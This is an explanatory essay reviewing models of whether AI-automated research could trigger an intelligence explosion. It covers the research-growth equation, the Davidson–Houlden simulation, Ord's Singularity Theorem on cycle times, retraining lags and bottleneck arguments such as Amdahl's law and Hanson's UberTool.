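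In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences offered to test the reasoning. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit in any case. AI differs because designers can change the equivalent of the pupil's brain, but it remains an open question whether a designer that is 10 per cent better would produce a successor that is 10 per cent better at designing.

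Chalmers thinks his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles replying to his original paper focused on it. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes, and Chalmers relies on faster hardware to make the later ones quick.

Even if the thesis fails and no design is much better than the human one, he argues, speed and numbers alone might come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which would require a speed-up of about 160 million times. At the thousandfold speed that Loosemore and Goertzel suggest, five years of thought would still take less than two days, although the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and uranium plants, and faster thinking would not speed up their construction. Speed and copying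 each give a large gain, but only once. After the copies fill the available computers, their number can grow further only if somebody builds more computers or research reduces the computing power each copy needs.

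## The view that software research can feed its own growth

When research reduces the compute an AI system needs to run, the same computers can run more copies of it, and the extra copies can do more research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this loop could make progress accelerate without any new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything in an AI system except the hardware: the architecture, training methods, data, fine-tuning and scaffold.

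Feedback alone is common. Better chips have long run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Eth and Davidson's claim is about self-sustaining acceleration.

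The loop would start with a large workforce, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. At first these copies might get much less done than the same number of people. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

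### Fizzle or explosion

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in which all progress consists of writing papers. The available computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same computers run two researchers.

Later ideas are harder to find. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but the number of papers needed grows faster, so progress slows.

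Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, written in a month and a half, and the third takes four and a half papers, written in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all the doublings fit into eight months, at which point the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite.

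Software progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. This happens if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

### The research-growth equation

The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of how technology advances:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute supplies. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that represents how productive that labour is.

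The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort and lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, since some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. To see its effect, divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

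If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve a growth rate about 29 per cent lower each time A doubles. A fixed workforce therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that modern economies had grown steadily because the number of researchers had also been rising exponentially.

With human researchers, L depends on how many people a company can hire. Once AI does all the research, L depends on the software itself. The labour available is the compute set aside for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it:

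L = C × A

Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made much the same move in 1985, for AI researchers working on faster computers. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The stock of chips is fixed, so δ × C^λ is a constant. What remains is the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. In that case the returns to research, r = λ/β, are also above 1. So p is above 1 exactly when r is, though their values can differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1 and r is 1.2.

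Researchers prefer r because they can estimate it before AI does any research. If the workforce and the software have both grown at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, or the growth rate of A would have changed. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If the number of researchers doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2. Estimates for real AI research fall on both sides of 1.

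Eth and Davidson's toy model assumes no duplicated effort, so λ is 1 and each doubling takes 2^β times as many papers as the last. If each doubling takes three times as many papers, β is about 1.6 and r is about 0.6. If it takes 1.5 times as many, β is about 0.6 and r is about 1.7.

The equation assumes that r stays constant as research accumulates, so that every doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. Eth and Davidson think this plausible because researchers find the easier ideas first, and because a good idea usually improves software by some percentage rather than a fixed amount. They also point to manufacturing, where the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. The evidence is indirect, since factory costs fall partly because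 workers get more practice. Eth and Davidson say that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis.

### How fast the doublings shorten

With AI doing the research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and so multiplies the time the next doubling takes by 2^(β−λ). If the first doubling takes a time T and λ is greater than β, the time needed for all the doublings together is

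T ÷ (1 − 2^(β−λ))

The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12 months | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | None |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | After 14.9 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | After 3.4 years |

An "explosion" with λ − β at 0.1 would be hard to notice for some time. After five years, efficiency would have doubled about 5.9 times, compared with five times without acceleration.

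The date of the asymptote depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on r. An r of 1.2 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, which puts the asymptote 15 years away. It could also come from a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, which puts the asymptote 29 years away because λ − β is only 0.05. Heavy duplication of effort slows growth even when returns are high enough to sustain it.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every later doubling time is proportional to it. Eth and Davidson consider cases where full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. With r at 3 and no duplicated effort, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they guess is comparable to today's yearly progress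 from software and hardware combined.

### The Davidson–Houlden simulation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the timing and likelihood of this growth in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They first had to define "full automation", which could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones. In their definition, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

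They then make two changes to the equation. The first adds experimental compute as an input to research, using the Cobb–Douglas formula that Cotra uses, with labour raised to the power α and experimental compute to the power 1 − α. The power on labour falls from λ to λα and, because experimental compute is fixed, r becomes λα/β. With their central values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. Other researchers dispute whether labour can make up for scarce compute as easily as this formula implies.

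Davidson and Houlden's second change is to add a ceiling, because software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. They lower r by an equal amount at every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. On the central values, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress speeds up until that point and then slows down.

They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

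| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys, a simple formula and judgement |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | A measurement from computer vision, with several judged adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Largely guesswork |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values of λ and α |

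The initial speed-up is the software acceleration factor just after full automation, before any compounding. Five AI researchers surveyed put the speed-up in overall AI progress between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 for software alone. Answers to the survey's separate questions about each source of speed-up implied 28.

Their own formula gives about 15, which comes from multiplying two gains. Having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel raises the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it more, by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because one faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. They settled on a median of 8, lower than most of these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

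Davidson and Houlden state the results in years of AI progress at the recent overall pace. They assume that software supplied half of that progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress. The last column below gives their odds. As a simple check, the column before it gives the odds if software progress jumped by the initial speed-up and then held that pace, with no feedback, until it reached the limit.

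| Outcome | Average software speed-up needed | Odds without feedback | Odds in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 | 0% | 12% |

The best-known result, a chance of about 60 per cent of making three years of progress in one year, hardly depends on the loop, because progress speeds up after the initial jump in some runs and slows down in others, and the two roughly cancel over a whole year. Anyone who doubts that figure has more reason to question the range of 2 to 32 for the initial jump. The loop matters for the more extreme outcomes. It roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and ten years in four months could not happen without it.

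Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today and might be more than 10 times. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They don't expect progress to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

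The simulation leaves out the time needed to check that a new system is safe or legal, which makes progress look faster. It also assumes that the company buys no more chips after full automation, which is unlikely and makes progress look slower. In another version, AI's contribution builds up over five years instead of arriving at once, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent. The rise probably comes more from the higher r and greater room for improvement assumed in that version than from the gradual start. A further version, which allows for the time it takes to retrain models, gives almost the same odds as the original.

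### Adding chips and investment

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, improve chip technology or help to produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop, which is the quickest to start, about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for the chip technology loop and about 80 per cent for the chip production loop.

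In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research together. In their model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

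The condition on software is weaker if AI also improves chips. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip design, and better software and better chips each multiply the amount of AI labour. When cumulative research effort doubles, AI labour gains the doublings from software plus the doublings from chips, so growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, growth would slow down with either loop alone but accelerate with both.

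In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity within six years. This can happen even if there are some tasks that AI cannot yet do, provided that AI takes them over fast enough.

Even if r is below 1 in software, a take-off could therefore still happen through a wider loop that includes chip design, factories and investment. That loop would involve many companies and be much easier for outsiders to see than a software explosion, which could happen inside one company on computers it already owns.

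### More labour or more intelligence

All these models measure AI research by the amount of labour. In the basic version, A rises as AI researchers become cheaper to run, but they don't become cleverer. Ord therefore objects that this version describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, though he still regards it as something of a lower bound.

Eth and Davidson try to account for intelligence by counting a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. But this requires a judgment about how many copies a more capable system is worth. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies, and they admit that such conversions are speculative.

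The labour model is a lower bound only if none of its other assumptions is too optimistic. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it overstates how well weak researchers can substitute for strong ones. The model treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

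Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. When AI can do half the tasks, output cannot exceed about six times what people achieve alone, however efficient AI becomes, on Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

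Each of the two has its own version of r. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and the lower one determines the pace. The labour model is therefore a lower bound only for AI that can already do every research task, which Davidson and Houlden assume from the start. For AI that can do only some of them, the model may overestimate the acceleration.

Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Under an assumption about how research work is split between long and short tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The central estimates of r are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins. In 49 per cent of simulated draws, both values exceed 1,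 but Tadepalli declines to treat this figure as a probability.

Efficiency has the lower r in 80 per cent of the draws. On this evidence, Ord's objection is less damaging than it might be, because capability, which the labour model omits, seems to be growing fast enough. It is less clear that efficiency, which the model includes, is doing so. However, the capability estimate relies heavily on METR's tasks, whose solutions are fairly easy to check. If AI learns to judge research directions more slowly than it learns to write longer programs, the estimate is too high.

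Extra copies may also speed up research less than the equation implies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to treating λ as a constant. With a constant λ, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. This implies that enough of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. But they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and this would take time however many engineers there were.

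Amdahl's law puts a similar limit on a single project. Trammell applies the idea to research as a whole and lets the limit change. Better tools for dividing and recombining work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, let more researchers be useful at once. If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate.

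The historical record can therefore provide stronger evidence against an explosion than for one. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. The record is also weak evidence about λ after a sudden 900-fold jump, since even the rapid recent growth in staff at leading AI companies was only about 2.4-fold a year, by Tadepalli's estimate.

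Trammell also sees ways in which AI researchers could make faster progress than the equation predicts. They could develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and they would not leave to start rival companies. Developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than that of human colleagues, although today's copies share the same biases to an unusual degree. To measure how much extra copies add, Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed time on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. The results would show at what size a group starts mostly duplicating its own work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that size.

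## The view that the time per improvement cycle sets the limit

Ord's objection that each improvement cycle takes time also applies to the research-growth equation. He argues that growth can reach infinity only if that time shrinks towards zero. An old model of ever-faster computers shows how this could happen.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to the falling price of computing once AI systems did the research behind it. Ord restates the idea in its simplest form. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

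2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computer speed goes to infinity at the end of them.

Solomonoff's own version also tracks how much money goes into AI computers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI systems together, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending. Then

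dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Money buys AI researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that people alone would halve the price every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at fixed prices would buy AI systems equal to the whole human community, and the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

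The argument does not require the doublings. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. He got exponential growth when speed was proportional to knowledge and, to his surprise, a singularity when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge.

The same contrast appears in the length of each cycle. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The first 100 cycles take about 10 years, the first 10,000 take about 20, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 3.3 years.

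In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in finite time lies where dx/dt is barely more than linear in x. The equation dx/dt = x × (1 + log x) gives growth that is far faster than exponential but finite on every date. If the bracket is squared, x reaches infinity at t = 1. The growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p cannot produce the first kind of growth, because every p above 1 produces an asymptote. Ord thinks the narrow range of cases between exponential growth and an asymptote becomes much wider once a model includes the time each cycle takes.

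### Cycles of fixed length

Ord calls the time one improvement cycle takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If every cycle takes four months, capability grows 8-fold in a year if it doubles each cycle and 64-fold if it quadruples.

Even much larger gains do not produce an asymptote. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each cycle squares it. It reaches 4, 16 and 256 in the first year, and about 18 billion billion by the end of the second. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on any given date, because only a finite number of cycles can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

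Doubling time is a poor guide here. Capability doubles four times in the third cycle, or once a month, and eight times in the fourth, or once every two weeks. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at four months. The same reasoning applies if cycles get shorter but have some minimum length. If every cycle takes at least a week, a year has room for at most 52 successive cycles.

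### The Singularity Theorem

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on the capability gained in each. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total (the Zeno condition)
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound (the boundlessness condition)

Both conditions are necessary for capability to grow without limit in a finite time. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability stays below some fixed level however many cycles there are. Together the conditions are sufficient, because for any level of capability, some cycle takes the system past it, and that cycle ends before the finite total time is up.

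A system that narrowly misses one condition has no singularity, however far it exceeds the other. Ord compares two systems. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second system has a singularity, because its cycle times add up to a finite total, while those of the first, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, do not.

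If the unit of time is a year and both systems start at a capability of 1, the capability of the system without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The system with a singularity needs a million cycles and more than 13 years to gain about 14 points, and its asymptote is a century away. Over the next decade, the system without the singularity is the greater worry. The theorem classifies curves by their eventual behaviour, which is a poor measure of how dangerous they are before then. Ord accepts this, and says that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

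Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the research-growth equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They assume that better software adds to research labour only after a fixed delay, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good the software is now. Any delay removes the asymptote, however high the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had become 100 times as efficient would be 10,000 times as efficient about half a year later, and 100 million times half a year after that.

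The delay makes a large difference early on. With Li and colleagues' illustrative values, efficiency goes to infinity after about 17 months if there is no delay. Solving their delayed equation from the same starting point gives only about a tenfold gain by then. The proof assumes that all feedback is delayed, so it does not cover a system in which some gains feed back immediately.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. The number is the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A gain leads to larger gains in later cycles if the number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1. The length of a cycle is not part of this number, but it limits the pace of improvement because an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction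 number in each cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research effort the developer adds. Delayed neutrons limited the pace of Fermi's reactor in the same way.

### Four phases of growth

Ord considers it very unlikely that any developer could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. If each cycle raises capability by the same percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases:

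1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose capability doubles in each cycle, and the cycles take 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5. If the cycle time kept halving, capability would become infinite at 24 months. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. At 24 months capability is 32 times its starting level, and it then doubles every month, growing another 4,096-fold over the next year. The acceleration factor, measured against a baseline of one doubling a year, rises to 12 and stays there.

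As long as the gain per cycle stays the same, the acceleration factor cannot exceed the length of the human-speed cycle divided by that of the shortest possible cycle. With a minimum of one day instead of one month, the factor in this example would be 365. Showing the length of the minimum is therefore much more informative than showing that one exists. The limit is also weaker if gains per cycle grow as AI improves, which Ord allows for. Growth would then stay faster than exponential even after the cycle stops shrinking.

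The final plateau could be far below the limits of physics. Ord suggests that progress might stop at the best possible neural network or silicon chip, with better kinds of system still out of reach. It might also stop because training data lack some kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out.

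### How long real cycles take

The possible loops differ greatly in length. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion", a March 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, estimates the lags in the software, chip technology and chip production loops. The table combines these estimates with some of Ord's.

| Loop | Improvement | Time before it can help with research |
|---|---|---|
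| Software | New scaffold | Seconds to a day |
| Software | Newly trained leading model | About 3 months |
| Chip technology | Better chips from existing factories | Many months |
| Chip production | New chip factories | Years |
| Chip technology | A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process | Decades |

A scaffold that rewrites itself has by far the shortest cycle, but Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside it stays the same. In the terms of his theorem, it does well on the Zeno condition but fails on boundlessness. New models and new chips offer much larger gains, but their cycles are long. Yudkowsky, who prefers small, quick gains, is betting that the fast loops will keep producing them, while Ord argues that they won't for long without improvements from the slow loops.

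Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest steps need not limit the overall speed. Developers will automate the fast steps first, and the resulting progress can then shorten the slow ones, for instance through better ways of building chip factories. Some slow steps also contribute little. Basic materials science can take a very long time to affect chips, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that chip design and better chip-making machines matter more. Factories can often start printing a new design right away, whereas new machines must first be built and installed.

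The software loop's gains before it slows could therefore affect all the other loops. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months, and the resulting technology cuts the lags in chip-making before software progress fades. In another, the software loop slows after a thousandfold gain, and the chip loops begin closer to their present speed.

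Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double about every day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years, though it offers this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast. A developer could deploy and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. For chip production, the evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so the total computing done by their brains, in days. This shows that one kind of computer can be copied quickly, but a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how quickly machines could build chips that can. A doubling time of one day is still a minimum, so Forethought and Ord disagree more about how short the shortest cycle might be than about whether there is one.

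### Whether retraining slows the software loop

Training a new model is the longest wait in the software loop, so it is the obvious candidate for setting the minimum cycle length. But Davidson argues in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that software progress can shorten training runs. When a new method makes training twice as efficient, developers usually train a better model on the same compute, but they could instead train an equally good model on half the compute, in half the time.

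Davidson estimates very roughly that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The cycle therefore becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

Retraining slows acceleration more when acceleration would otherwise be very rapid. If the pace doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the number of software doublings needed from one to two. When acceleration is weak, retraining has little effect. With the central values of the Davidson–Houlden simulation, the pace at first takes about 20 software doublings to double, and retraining adds only one more. This helps explain why the simulation gave almost the same odds when it allowed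 for retraining.

This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start. When AI takes over all the research in this scenario, a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in recent years. From then on, half the compute goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

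| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that it would probably take at least ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter by the time it began. He calls the work a rough research note.

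Ord's theorem is consistent with these results. Capability reaches infinity in Davidson's model because training time can keep falling towards zero, as the Zeno condition requires. Eth and Davidson do not claim that a real developer could keep shortening its training runs forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further research cannot lower.

Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which is about 40 doublings. If one doubling in every six goes into faster training, a three-month training run would end up taking about a day. The cycle would then be about a hundredth of its original length and would stop shrinking. This also assumes that developers can spread a run over enough chips at once to use the whole gain as speed. Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion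 much more if they can't.

Some improvements avoid the wait because they need no new training run. Davidson's examples include better prompts, better use of tools, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it costs less to run. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover this kind of immediate feedback, which Davidson thinks could allow a very fast take-off. Forethought expects the returns from these improvements to diminish at some point, after which the time it takes to train new models would again limit the pace of software progress.

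## The view that the slowest inputs set the pace

Retraining is only one of the slow steps in AI development. A developer also has to run experiments, gather data, judge which results to believe and decide what to try next. If some of these steps stay slow no matter how capable the AI becomes, they limit the pace of the whole process and keep the acceleration factor modest.

### How one slow step limits the whole cycle

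Amdahl's law limits how quickly many copies of an AI can finish one project, and it also applies to a whole development cycle. If a share s of the cycle's original time cannot be sped up, the whole cycle can run at most 1 ÷ s times as fast. For a share of 20 per cent, the limit is 5 times as fast.

Real gains would be smaller than the limit, because the other steps would still take some time. In the table, a 100-day cycle has 50 days of coding, 30 days of experiments and 20 days of judgement, in which people decide what the results mean and what to do next.

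| Change | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 5 days | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Coding 100 times faster | 0.5 days | 30 | 20 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Coding 10 times and experiments 3 times faster | 5 days | 10 | 20 | 35 | 2.9 |
| The same, with judgement twice as fast | 5 days | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |

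Once coding is 10 times faster, another tenfold speedup saves only four and a half days. A system can therefore become far better at one part of the work without shortening the cycle much.

The last row shows how a developer could respond. At the start, halving the time for judgement would shorten the cycle by a tenth. After the other steps have sped up, it would shorten the cycle by more than a quarter, so the developer has much more reason to work on speeding up judgement. The limit holds only if some step stays slow permanently despite that effort, and that may not be the step that is slowest today. Even a limit of 5 would fit ten years of progress into two, which is faster than the three years of progress in one that Davidson and Houlden thought slightly more likely than not.

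Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models a case in which the slow step is testing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, assumes that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but does not make the test any shorter. With probability β, the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are good. The chance that a test is useful is then

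β + (1 − β) × r

A brilliant researcher might have a β of 0.9, and an ordinary one a β of 0.1. If half the ideas are good, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the brilliant researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in 100 is good, their chances are 0.901 and 0.109, so the brilliant researcher is 8.3 times as fast. With these values of β, the ratio can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

Progress can be slow even when the ratio is high. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, but 902 when each test took 100. Intelligence helped most when most ideas were bad, but the researcher still had to run the tests.

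The result assumes that a cleverer researcher cannot design a quicker test, but Loosemore and Goertzel expect that one would. The ceiling of 9 also depends on how good the ordinary researcher is, and would be 90 if β were 0.01 instead of 0.1. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

### Hanson's UberTool

Robin Hanson argues that progress depends on many small innovations, most of which come from outside any one team. He and Yudkowsky debated this online in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

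Tools often help people improve other tools, and sometimes the chain forms a circle: A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Hanson thinks that such circles occasionally set off a burst of mutual improvement, which usually ends quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which finds a promising set of tools and uses each version to build the next. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

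The nearest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of the century and foreseen in detail what people would do with it. Yet the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

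Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. To be effective, most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

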